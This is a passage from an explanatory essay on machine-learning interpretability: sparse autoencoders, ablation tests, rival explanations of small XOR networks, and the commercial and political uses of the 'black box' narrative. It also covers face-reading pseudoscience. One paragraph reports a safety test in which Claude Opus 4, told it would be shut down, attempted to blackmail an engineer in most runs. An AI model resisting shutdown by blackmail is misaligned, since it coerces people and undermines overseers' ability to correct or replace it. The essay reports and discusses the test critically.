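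They aren't sufficient for the finer details in the sharper image, which come from the simulations and can't yet be confirmed by any independent method. PRIMO's agreement with the 2019 image isn't fully independent support either, because PRIMO uses the same observations and takes its estimate of the black hole's mass partly from the earlier analysis. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescopes' normal resolution. Doboszewski and Elder regard conclusions based on the extra sharpness as unreliable.

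They conclude that there is little reason to demand interpretable methods when scientists can establish reliability in other ways. That is a sound policy for routine work, such as watching how M87's ring changes from year to year. It helps less with Sagittarius A*, or with the cosmology network that couldn't transfer from one set of simulations to another. Tests revealed both failures, but scientists need to know more about how the models work to repair them.

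## Judging interpretability as a science

When tests show that a model fails, people who want to repair it need to know what is happening inside it. Any claim about its inner workings is a scientific hypothesis, and a wrong one can fit the evidence quite well, as the Clock formula did for a network that used the Pizza method. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have therefore tried to say what makes an explanation of a network good, and how to distinguish a good explanation from one that is merely plausible.

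### Studying networks like organisms

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks the way biologists study living things. In their view, most methods for explaining AI answer one narrow question each, such as which parts of an image affected a classification, and the answers together don't explain how the network works as a whole.

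Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If an apple has a paper label that reads "phone", CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights important parts of the image would mark the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's units found some that respond to both pictures and text. This finding explains the mistake and lets people predict similar ones.

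Biologists break down what an organism does into simpler tasks, work out which part does each task, and interfere with the parts to check. Sometimes they can also rebuild a system from its parts. Kästner and Crook recommend using these strategies together and revising the explanation after each round.

Their main case is a study of the image classifier InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues, published in the online journal Distill. Olah's group generated images that activated particular units as strongly as possible, and used them to sort the units in the first five layers into families, such as units for lines or for curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve units. Units that detect small striped patterns feed units for rough lines. These feed units for lines and simple curves, which combine into the curve units. This circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the group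 could describe its procedure in a few sentences.

### What an explanation has to be

Kästner and Crook mainly describe how to look for explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to define what researchers should be looking for. They have four requirements:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network itself, not the larger system around it, which may include tools, special prompts or a rule for choosing the next word. Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't count.
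- *Ontic*: the explanation refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a series of causes, but there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: the explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" only cites a law. A mechanistic explanation would add that the atoms vibrate more and move further apart.
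- *Falsifiable*: some possible observation would show that the explanation is wrong. "This unit responds to curves of any colour" is falsifiable, because a red curve might fail to activate the unit. "This unit helps with vision" hardly rules anything out.

An explanation can meet all four requirements and still be false, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also judge explanations by two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match what the network computes at each layer.

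The first XOR network, with the units h1 and h2, shows the difference. Suppose an explanation says that one unit detects "the first input without the second" and the other detects "the second without the first". This explanation is behaviourally faithful, because it gives the right output for all four inputs. But it is not explanatorily faithful, because it implies that both units are at zero when both inputs are on, whereas h1 is then at 2 and h2 at 1.

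That mistake is easy to catch in a network with two units. Researchers have several ways to test whether their methods would also catch it in a large network.

### Can the method recover a known answer?

Researchers can try a method on a system they already understand, as Chari and Pachter did with maps of cells. In a well-known 2016 paper, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried methods that neuroscientists use on brains on a microprocessor. The test was fair because engineers know how a microprocessor works, and the results were discouraging.

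One such method is to disable a part and see what goes wrong. Researchers do the same with networks by setting a unit to zero. Here is what happens in the first XOR network, where the output is h1 − 2·h2:

| Input | Intact network | Without h1 | Without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Suppose a researcher reads any output above one half as a 1 and anything else as a 0, and records only whether the answer is right. Without h2, the network goes wrong only on (1, 1), so she correctly concludes that h2 handles the case where both inputs are on. Without h1, the network goes wrong on (0, 1) and (1, 0) but still gets (1, 1) right, because −2 counts as 0. She wrongly concludes that h1 detects when exactly one input is on, when in fact h1 counts the inputs that are on and is highest for (1, 1).

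Whether the method works depends on what she measures. She could have avoided the mistake by recording the outputs themselves, because the drop from 0 to −2 shows that h1 was contributing to the answer for (1, 1) and that h2 was cancelling its contribution.

Oh notes that researchers studying large trained networks rarely have a true explanation with which to compare theirs, and that people still dispute whether one exists. Researchers can build a mechanism into a network by hand and check whether a method finds it. Failure counts against the method, but a method that succeeds might still miss the messier mechanisms that training produces.

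Mathematical proofs can also expose bad methods. SHAP and similar methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that these methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves.

### Would a random network look just as good?

A method can also go wrong by finding explanations where there is little to explain. Drug trials guard against a similar error by giving some patients a placebo. The equivalent for interpretability is to test the method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

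Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on sparse autoencoders, the second networks that researchers train to break activations down into features. They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
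- the same model as it was before training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size;
- the trained model with most of its weights replaced, but with its original representations of words;
- a control that uses the trained weights but represents a word by new random numbers every time it occurs.

They trained autoencoders on each version and took 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model then described each feature, based on texts that activated it. To score a description, they showed a language model texts with certain words marked and asked it which marks were correct for the feature described. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

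In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to 0.5. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the activations of random and trained networks about equally well.

A random network scrambles its input, but it tends to scramble the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a pattern that occurs whenever the text contains "cat". The description "this feature responds to the word *cat*" is then correct and deserves a high score, even though the pattern comes from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. In the control, where "cat" looks different every time, the autoencoder can't find such a pattern. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even amplify structure already present in language, though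 they don't claim to know the exact cause.

They did find that the entropy of a feature's activity separates trained networks from random ones. Entropy is higher when the activity is spread over more words. It is 0 bits if all the activity falls on "cat", and 2 bits if it falls equally on "cat", "dog", "horse" and "cow". In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, entropy was usually lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

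Other comparisons have favoured trained networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues report that random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low. Earlier researchers found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer language models, and another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. So the usual scores sometimes reflect learning, but a high score alone doesn't show that learning has taken place.

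The result is a much weaker objection to studies that also test what a feature does, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped the features for Texas with those for California. A random network has not learned any state capitals, so the same swap could not redirect it from one capital to another.

### Does changing the part change the behaviour?

Such interventions are the best evidence in many studies of language models, but what they establish depends on the claim. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has set out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt them:

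- *Information*: people can tell from the pattern whether the input has the property.
- *Use*: the model does worse at its task when researchers remove that information.
- *Misrepresentation*: by inserting the pattern, researchers can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't.

A linear probe tests only for information. The unit h2 meets all three conditions for the property "both inputs are on". Its value shows whether both are on, and without it the network gets (1, 1) wrong. To test for misrepresentation, we can run the network on (0, 1) but set h2 to 1, the value it normally has only for (1, 1). The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0, so the network gives its answer for (1, 1) although only one input is on.

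Researchers can turn swaps like this into a score. They write down the algorithm they think the network follows, make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and count how often the two results agree. For the XOR network, we might propose that h1 detects "at least one input is on", that h2 detects "both are on", and that the answer is 1 when h1's condition holds and h2's doesn't. In each swap, we run the network on one of the four inputs but give h1 or h2 the value it has for any one of the four, so there are 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 swaps. The algorithm and the network agree on all 32, so the proposal gets a perfect score.

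However, the proposal that h1 *counts* the inputs also gets a perfect score. The two descriptions disagree about whether h1 distinguishes one input from two. h1 does distinguish them, but the difference disappears when we read the outputs as 0 or 1. More than one explanation can therefore get a perfect score on interventions.

### One network, many explanations

The two descriptions of h1 are at least similar. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that conflict outright. One of their networks computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some and drop the rest, few enough for a computer to try them all.

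Méloux and colleagues tested both of the main approaches in the field. Some researchers look for a circuit that behaves like the whole network and then interpret its units. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for places where it might be carried out. Neither approach led to a single explanation:

- several circuits matched the full network without any errors;
- a single circuit allowed several interpretations of its units;
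- the researchers tried two different algorithms, and both got a perfect score on interventions;
- each of these algorithms fitted in several different places in the network.

Some of these conflicts may be milder than they seem, because a network can contain two circuits that could each perform the task alone. It would then be a mistake to ask which one is *the* circuit for the task. The conflict between the two algorithms is harder to explain away.

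XOR also has only four possible inputs, which gives researchers few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. A larger task would give them more, but a larger network contains many more candidate circuits, so it isn't obvious that scaling up reduces the problem.

These results are awkward for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who believe that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's famous argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Satellite navigation, for example, works, and it relies on the theory of relativity. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a successful network probably represents real things in the world. They apply the same argument to explanations of networks. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation correctly predicted the activations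 at every layer, and the effects of researchers' interventions, but was badly wrong.

The argument is weak if the test is easy to pass. If a computer tries 1,000 wrong explanations, each with a 1 per cent chance of passing, about ten will pass by chance, which is no miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that current tests may be much too weak. They think the explanation of the network that adds on a circle meets their standard, and that some others do less well.

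In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether researchers should expect a network to have a unique explanation. Biologists can describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules. No level is the only correct one, and the most useful level depends on what the biologist wants to know. Williams and colleagues think researchers who look for the one true way to divide up a network may mistake ordinary differences between levels for failures of their methods.

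This is good advice, but it doesn't resolve the conflicts between explanations of the XOR network. A description of a heart and a description of its cells can both be true, but Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and type of explanation fixed, so their explanations are rival answers to the same question. They mention the option of requiring only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. That would be enough for some engineering, but not for someone who wants to know what the network will do in conditions where the explanations predict different things.

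### Telling rival explanations apart

When two explanations pass the same tests, researchers need a test for which the explanations predict different results. Olah's group faced a rival explanation of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, that the units responded to a limited set of curved objects and not to curves in general. A hundred photographs of wheels, plates and coins wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict a response to them all. The researchers therefore made artificial images of curves. The units responded to the curves regardless of their colour or whether they were filled in, which counts against the rival explanation.

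A member of Olah's group also rebuilt the circuit by following the explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand. The new network's responses were very similar to those of the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that a hypothesis would very probably not have passed so well if it were false.

Rebuilding the circuit shows that the proposed procedure can produce the responses. It wouldn't by itself show that InceptionV1 uses that procedure, because different procedures can have similar results, as the Clock and the Pizza do. But the researchers had also traced the connections in InceptionV1 itself. The two pieces of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses, and together they make a strong case.

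Addition modulo 113 is what mathematicians call a group operation, and so is combining two rotations of a cube into a single rotation. Networks that learn such operations are useful for comparing explanations because people understand the mathematics completely. For addition, the Pizza's weak spots are enough to tell it apart from the Clock.

Rival explanations can also turn out to be compatible, as the Clock and the Pizza would be if both were versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. In 2024 Jaburi, Wilson Wu and two other colleagues set out to unify and verify explanations of networks trained on group operations. One demanding way to compare such explanations would be to see how well each meets ARC's standard.

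### The theory inside the methods

All these tests rely on assumptions about networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Andrews' criticism of the theory-free ideal to their own field. They argue that researchers cannot learn a network's concepts without imposing human ideas on it, and that those who believe they have no theory can easily end up with a wrong one.

Sparse autoencoders are their main example. The method doesn't need labelled data, but anyone who uses it still assumes that features are directions in the space of activations and that only a few are active at once. Suppose a network predicts the weather. Every weather report has a temperature, so a feature for temperature would be active all the time, and the autoencoder's penalty for active features discourages that. The autoencoder might instead find separate features for "freezing", "mild" and "hot", even if the network represents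 temperature on a single scale.

The assumption about directions can also fail. If a network represented a number as a direction, moving further in that direction should give more of the same thing. But in the network that adds on a circle, researchers get from one number to the next by moving around the circle, and moving in a straight line takes them off it.

Researchers also choose how to set up the autoencoder, and some versions keep only the strongest features for each input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this assumes a feature is rarely both weak and important. The assumption may often be true, but some weak signals are important, such as a faint smell of gas.

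Researchers also choose the number of features. A small autoencoder might find one feature for fruit, while a larger one finds separate features for apples and pears. This is called feature splitting, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right. They think there may be no need to decide, because different divisions can suit different purposes.

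Then somebody has to choose the texts or images and label the results. The choice of texts can create a pattern that isn't really there, as in the BERT study, where a neuron's apparent meaning vanished with a different data set. Labelling is also uncertain, because a pattern that is active for every photograph of a cat could stand for cats or for cat-shaped things. Photographs of toy cats would help to decide between these labels, but only if the researcher thinks of including them. When a language model writes the labels, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment, the assumptions it has learned also affect them.

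Williams and colleagues add that the word "feature" causes confusion because researchers use it both for a pattern inside the model and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Whether a model represents its user's mood, for example, is a different question from whether it does so with one unit or a thousand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpreting a network requires a theory of networks but only minimal knowledge of the network's subject. They hope that researchers can learn biology from a network that predicts protein shapes without knowing much biology beforehand. Researchers may be able to find a pattern this way, but recognising what it represents can require more knowledge of the subject. Nanda and colleagues could make sense of the addition network because they knew how cosines and sines combine. A researcher who had never heard of chemical bonds could hardly recognise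 a feature that represented one. This resembles the dispute between Andrews and Termine's group about building models, and Andrews' side seems stronger here because labelling a feature means relating it to the subject.

The purpose of an explanation also matters because it determines how precise the explanation has to be, and people must decide how to measure that precision. Reading the XOR network's outputs as 0 or 1 made two explanations equally good, but using the exact numbers would have distinguished them.

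None of this makes interpretability arbitrary, since a physicist who cools an instrument to reduce noise also relies on theory. But researchers should state their assumptions and, where possible, test them. They can train autoencoders of several sizes and report which findings stay the same, or repeat the analysis with different texts. A finding that survives such changes is less likely to be a product of the method.

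### Explanatory optimism

Some assumptions are too broad for any single experiment to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a principle they call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", a notion that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for future work to define.

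Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it and people could never understand it, however good the explanation. Humphreys and Fazi worried about this possibility. If explanatory optimism is true, networks have few or no alien concepts that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present explanatory optimism as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and invite others to make it precise and then prove or refute it.

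They do suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and shouldn't depend on the number of possible inputs. This still allows long explanations. If the number of words grew with the square root of the number of parameters, a model with a billion parameters would need about 32,000 words, roughly a third of a book. A model with a trillion would need a million words, which would fill a shelf of books but which people could still read.

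It is hard to say what would falsify the principle, which is a weakness by the standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for explanations. If nobody could understand some future network, a defender could reply that the network belongs to a different complexity class, and nobody could refute this until someone defined the classes.

Researchers may not need the principle. A researcher can look for the mechanism behind one kind of mistake without believing that people could understand most of what the network does, just as doctors study diseases without assuming that most are curable. Kästner and Crook make a more modest case for optimism. They point out that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things, and they see little reason to think that networks contain structure too alien for people to grasp. They say the evidence is good enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

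### In defence of an immature science

New sciences often work with poor instruments. In 1610 Galileo saw something real when he looked at Saturn through his telescope, but he mistook it for three separate bodies. Nearly fifty years later Christiaan Huygens, who had a better telescope, published the explanation that Saturn has a ring. Features from sparse autoencoders may be similar, in that the patterns exist but researchers don't yet know which are parts of the network's mechanism.

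Interpretability researchers have also found many of the field's problems themselves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from several leading laboratories and universities, listed many things their methods can't do. Heap and colleagues want researchers to routinely compare trained networks with random ones and to measure how abstract the features are, but they don't recommend giving up on autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues this work by examining whether the method beats random baselines. Finding errors shows that the usual scientific checks are working, although it doesn't correct the explanations already published.

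Kästner and Crook defend borrowing strategies from biology, which may seem unpromising because biologists still don't fully understand the brain. Like Potts, they argue that networks are much easier to study than living things, and they add that researchers can design networks to be easier to study.

A more serious objection is that finding a mechanism takes a lot of skilled work, and companies may release new models faster than researchers can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook expect some findings to carry over from one model to the next, since many models have similar architectures. The Clock and the Pizza are a reason for caution, because similar networks learned these two different algorithms for the same task. Kästner and Crook also suggest that slowness could be an advantage. If the law required some mechanistic understanding before a company could use a model where mistakes are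 dangerous, governments and the public would have more time to respond.

Explanations of models can be useful even if they are never complete. Oh defends approximate explanations on the grounds that scientists regularly simplify in order to understand. Astronomers can treat the Earth as a single point when they calculate its orbit, even though it is nearly 13,000 kilometres across. They can't do this when they explain the tides, because tides arise from the Moon pulling harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side.

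An approximation of this kind is safe to use when people know where it fails. In an attribution graph, the error nodes mark those places. To judge an autoencoder's interpretability score, readers need to know what a random network would have scored.

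## Who tells the black box story, and what it is used for

The black box narrative says that machine-learning models are by nature beyond human understanding. Interpretability researchers can at least say where their explanations stop, but most people hear about opacity from executives, investors, politicians and journalists, who are seldom as precise. Some people gain from telling the black box story and others from denying it, so we should ask who makes each claim and, separately, whether it is true.

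### A developer who says nobody understands the models

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He compared training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but not the exact shape that results.

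This is the meaning claim, and Amodei treats the opacity as a practical problem. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers will have a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that finds most of a model's faults. He therefore tells only half of the black box narrative, since he says that nobody understands the models yet but thinks that people can.

He also calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is an exaggeration. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. But this may be the first time engineers have been unable to explain a machine they built themselves, even though they can inspect every part of it.

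Amodei traces many problems to opacity. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour they haven't seen, and banks can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. He wants more people to work on interpretability and wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, though he thinks it is too early to require interpretability tests. He also wants export controls on chips to China, because a one- or two-year lead might give interpretability researchers time to catch up.

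All of this would suit Anthropic. The company already has a published safety policy, and export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei says it will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" with customers who need explanations. These interests are a reason to check his claims. The evidence supports his main point, since Anthropic's own researchers can explain only some of their models' answers. His case for export controls also depends on assumptions about China and how companies would use the extra time.

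### An investor who said the problem was solved

In 2023, by contrast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President and the UK Parliament that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", referring to the worry that AI models are black boxes. The statement is quoted here from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI. The signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum.

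Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Casado later admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread what he signed and that it was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, nobody is known to have written to either government to correct the statement.

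According to the statement, the supposed solution ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". That makes it easy to confuse two black box claims, the access claim and the meaning claim. Publishing a model refutes only the access claim. ARC's network, for example, is published but still largely unexplained.

Andreessen Horowitz had reasons to want legislators to worry less about AI. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, sent to a committee of the House of Lords, the firm praised open-source models and warned that "overbearing regulations" could hand leadership in AI to China. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told the Senate forum that alarmist talk about AI could lead to misguided rules. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) opposed a Californian safety bill, arguing that it would hinder innovation and investment. These interests help explain how a false sentence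 got past so many people who had no wish to question it, though they don't show that the firm set out to deceive anyone.

The campaigners who exposed the claim also have a stake, because their case for stopping depends partly on how little anyone understands the models. They write that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that engineers had of the chess computer Deep Blue. They add that they didn't calculate this figure, so it has no weight as a measurement.

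Smaller businesses also have a commercial interest in whether models are seen as black boxes. In June 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer said of AI that even experts don't always know why it gives the answers it does, and that "It's a black box". Michael Capps began his own statement to the Senate with these words. Capps runs Howso, whose AI product can show which data led to an answer (WRAL TechWire, 2023), so the opacity of other people's models is a selling point for him. Eric Ho, the head of the interpretability company Goodfire, gains from the opposite message, that experts can work out what happens inside a model. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he says that deeply understanding a large language model is "very, very possible", after admitting that he is "very biased".

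### Keeping a secret and calling it a mystery

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accepts that Amodei is right about the inner workings of networks, but he objects that the industry uses this real puzzle to make other things look mysterious.

One of Salvaggio's examples is a safety test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 4. The researchers had it act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails from an engineer who planned to shut it down. The emails also implied that the engineer was having an affair. The model could only blackmail the engineer or accept the shutdown, and it attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. Axios reminded readers in its report that the workings of such models are a black box. Salvaggio sees little mystery in the result, because he thinks the researchers wrote the opening of a blackmail story and the model continued it.

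Readers need to know about the set-up, which explains a good deal. But "it continued the story" describes the task the model was trained to do, and describes little of the procedure it follows. It doesn't explain why the other 16 per cent of runs ended differently, or let anyone predict what the model would do with a real email account in an unstaged situation. It is also too simple to say, as Salvaggio does, that whatever appears most often in the training data happens most often in a model's text. The network that learned to add on a circle gave correct answers to thousands of sums that were not in its training data.

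He is more convincing when he distinguishes interpretability from transparency. A developer can be transparent about its choices without being able to interpret its model. Many companies add a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see, to every conversation. Elon Musk had promised that his company's model, Grok, would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". In Salvaggio's account, what set Grok apart when it arrived was a line in its system prompt instructing it to give "truthful and based insights". Anyone can understand that line. The companies also choose the training data, the rules for filtering it, and any changes their software makes to a user's message before the model receives it. When they keep these choices to themselves, the opacity comes from deliberate secrecy, one of the three sources of opacity that Burrell listed.

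The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, has made a broader charge in a series of talks on "algorithmic agnotology". The historian Robert Proctor uses "agnotology" to mean the strategic production of ignorance, and the word also means the study of it. Nelson compares algorithmic agnotology to the way the tobacco and fossil fuel industries sowed doubt about the harm their products did, according to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab's Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (2025).

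Her abstract for an April 2026 talk (Harvard History of Science, *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture*, 2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, about things that more research could reveal, from stochastic uncertainty, about things that are inherently unknowable. She argues that AI companies blur the two, so that a strategy of opacity looks like a technical necessity. Her distinction is close to the one between practical and principled opacity.

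A die can illustrate three kinds of ignorance. Nobody can know how the next throw will land. A casino that wonders whether the die favours sixes can find out by throwing it many times. If the manufacturer has already thrown it 10,000 times and kept the results secret, the casino only needs to see them. Language models involve all three kinds. Software usually picks a model's next word by a random draw, so nobody can be sure of it beforehand. Finding out what a feature means takes research. The company already has the results of its own safety tests but keeps them private. Going by Nelson's abstract, ignorance of the feature's meaning and ignorance of the test results would both count as epistemic, but the first calls for research and the second for disclosure.

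*When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*, a listener's account of Nelson's 2026 talk at a conference on AI safety and ethics, gives examples of what companies know but don't publish, including research, internal monitoring logs, and the findings of red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave. Some companies also publish safety information only on the day they release a model, which is too late for outsiders to object beforehand.

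The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because cigarette makers disputed findings that other scientists had published, whereas AI developers mostly hold back their own findings. Intent is also hard to prove. Nelson relies on companies' statements, press coverage and scholarly literature, which can show that the confusion exists and that companies benefit from it. Showing that they meant to create it would require internal documents like those that American courts eventually obtained from the tobacco companies. Amodei's essay fits the charge only in part, since he says that the opacity can be overcome and asks for disclosure laws.

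Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, adds an argument that doesn't depend on intent. She writes that opacity need not be intrinsic to AI tools, and that it results from commercial decisions to deploy systems nobody fully understands. Even if nobody can explain how a model works, the people who chose to release it and those who chose to use it for hiring or welfare payments can explain their decisions. The researcher Maya Indira Ganesh, quoted in the magazine HOLO, similarly says that people who think of AI as a black box demand explanations of algorithms instead of explanations from the institutions that run them.

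### Reading character from faces

The idea that a machine finds patterns beyond human judgement can lend authority to bad research. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) examines studies that claim to detect criminality, sexual orientation, political views or autism from photographs of faces. Reading character from outward appearance, or physiognomy, goes back to ancient Mesopotamia. Its methods largely fell out of favour with the defeat of the Nazi regime, which had used related theories to justify forced sterilisation. Companies now sell automated versions. One company claims that its product for defence contractors can recognise "bingo playing", "terrorism" and "pedophilia".

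Researchers often present machine learning as a way to avoid human prejudice. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained classifiers on identity photographs of Chinese men, about half of whom had criminal convictions. The best classifier was right 89.5 per cent of the time, and Wu and Zhang described the method as "free of any biases of subjective judgments of human observers". But people had decided whom to arrest and convict, and the classifier learned to reproduce their decisions. Andrews and colleagues connect such claims with the theory-free ideal.

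The checks that these studies fail are ordinary ones:

- *Where did the labels come from?* Kabir and colleagues sorted faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" without saying how. They probably relied on web searches for those words. All the "autistic" faces they printed show people with chromosomal disorders such as Down syndrome, and a search for criminals brings up mugshots.
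- *Does the label measure what its name suggests?* Psychologists call this construct validity. A conviction is not the same thing as a tendency to commit crimes, since poorer people are more likely to be arrested and convicted.
- *Could something else explain the result?* In the few photographs that Wu and Zhang published, the convicted men seem to be older and unsmiling and wear dark T-shirts, while the others wear white collars.
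- *Is the sample large enough?* One study of lie detection reported high accuracy on four people.

Clothing alone could make a classifier look accurate. If 90 per cent of the convicted men in a data set wear T-shirts and 90 per cent of the others wear collars, the rule "T-shirt means criminal" is right 90 per cent of the time, about as often as Wu and Zhang's best classifier. A test on new pictures from the same source wouldn't expose the mistake, just as it wouldn't with the wolves photographed in snow.

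Even if the 89.5 per cent accuracy were real, most of the men the classifier flagged would have no conviction in a population where convictions are rare. In a town of 10,000 men of whom 100 have convictions, a classifier with that accuracy for both groups would flag about 90 of the 100 and about 1,040 of the rest. Only 8 per cent of the men it flagged would have a conviction. Overlooking this effect is known as the base rate fallacy. Wu and Zhang later accused their critics of it, although they had themselves claimed strong evidence that such methods were valid.

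Some people reply that an accurate classifier must have found something real. Andrews and colleagues agree that the classifiers are accurate and that the photographs contain real patterns, but they object to how those patterns are explained. Wang and Kosinski, whose study of sexual orientation Sullivan also discusses, attributed the patterns to hormones in the womb. The strongest signal turned out to be head tilt and camera angle, and people choose the angle of their own dating photographs.

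In a later study of political views, Kosinski and two colleagues tried to remove such influences by telling students to hold their chins at a right angle to their bodies. The predictions correlated with the students' views at 0.22, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation. Saliency maps showed that the network relied on the slant of the eyebrows, the nostrils, the outer lips and the edge of the jaw. Tilting the head changes the apparent proportions of these parts. Kosinski's group suggested hormones, genes or development as causes of the link. Andrews and colleagues think it more likely that liberal students tilted their heads forward, and they recommend using a bite bar, a device that holds the jaw still.

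Andrews and colleagues ask for too much when they say that only evidence of a biological mechanism could support a biological explanation. Doctors relied mainly on studies of large groups of people to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, before anyone knew the mechanism in detail. But those doctors had worked hard to rule out other explanations, unlike the face-reading researchers.

### What opacity has to do with it

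Opacity didn't cause these failures. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) records that Wu and Zhang used four kinds of classifier, only one of which was a deep network. Another was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. Bad labels and misleading photographs would spoil the conclusions of any of them. The T-shirt rule is transparent but worthless as a test for criminality.

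Opacity does make such mistakes harder to notice. If Wu and Zhang's classifier had printed "T-shirt" next to each verdict, nobody would have taken its results for a discovery about faces. Opacity also leaves room for speculation, because when nobody knows what a network responds to, its makers can credit whichever cause they already believe in. *A Replication Study* (2019), which repeated the work on sexual orientation, says that it is not known how people or machines make such predictions.

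Opening the model helps only up to a point. Saliency maps highlighted the jaw and the eyebrows, which was useful evidence against the biological story, but Kosinski's group had the same maps and drew a different conclusion. Interpreting the maps still required knowing how a face looks when the head tilts, and settling the matter would require an experiment with a fixed head position. Even if a network did respond to the width of the jawbone, nobody could tell from its weights whether hormones were involved.

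### Does it matter who benefits?

A claim can be useful to somebody and still be true. Whether Amodei is right that nobody understands large models depends on what researchers can explain, not on whether Anthropic earns money from the claim.

Researchers with no model to sell also report that they can't explain large models. The list of unsolved problems by Sharkey and colleagues has contributors from Harvard, MIT, Northeastern University and several non-profit groups, as well as from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers outside the companies also have an interest in calling the problem unsolved, since funders rarely pay for work on a problem everybody considers solved. But they publish their methods, so others can try to do better.

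The interests of whoever makes a claim matter more when outsiders can't check it. If a company says it can't tell what its model's features mean, other researchers can try to interpret the features of open models and see whether they have more success. But if it says it can't tell how often its model gives dangerous advice, outsiders have to trust the company unless they can see its test results.

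### What a developer can disclose without opening the model

Much of what the public wants to know doesn't require anyone to interpret a single weight. Legislators, customers or auditors can ask a developer for:

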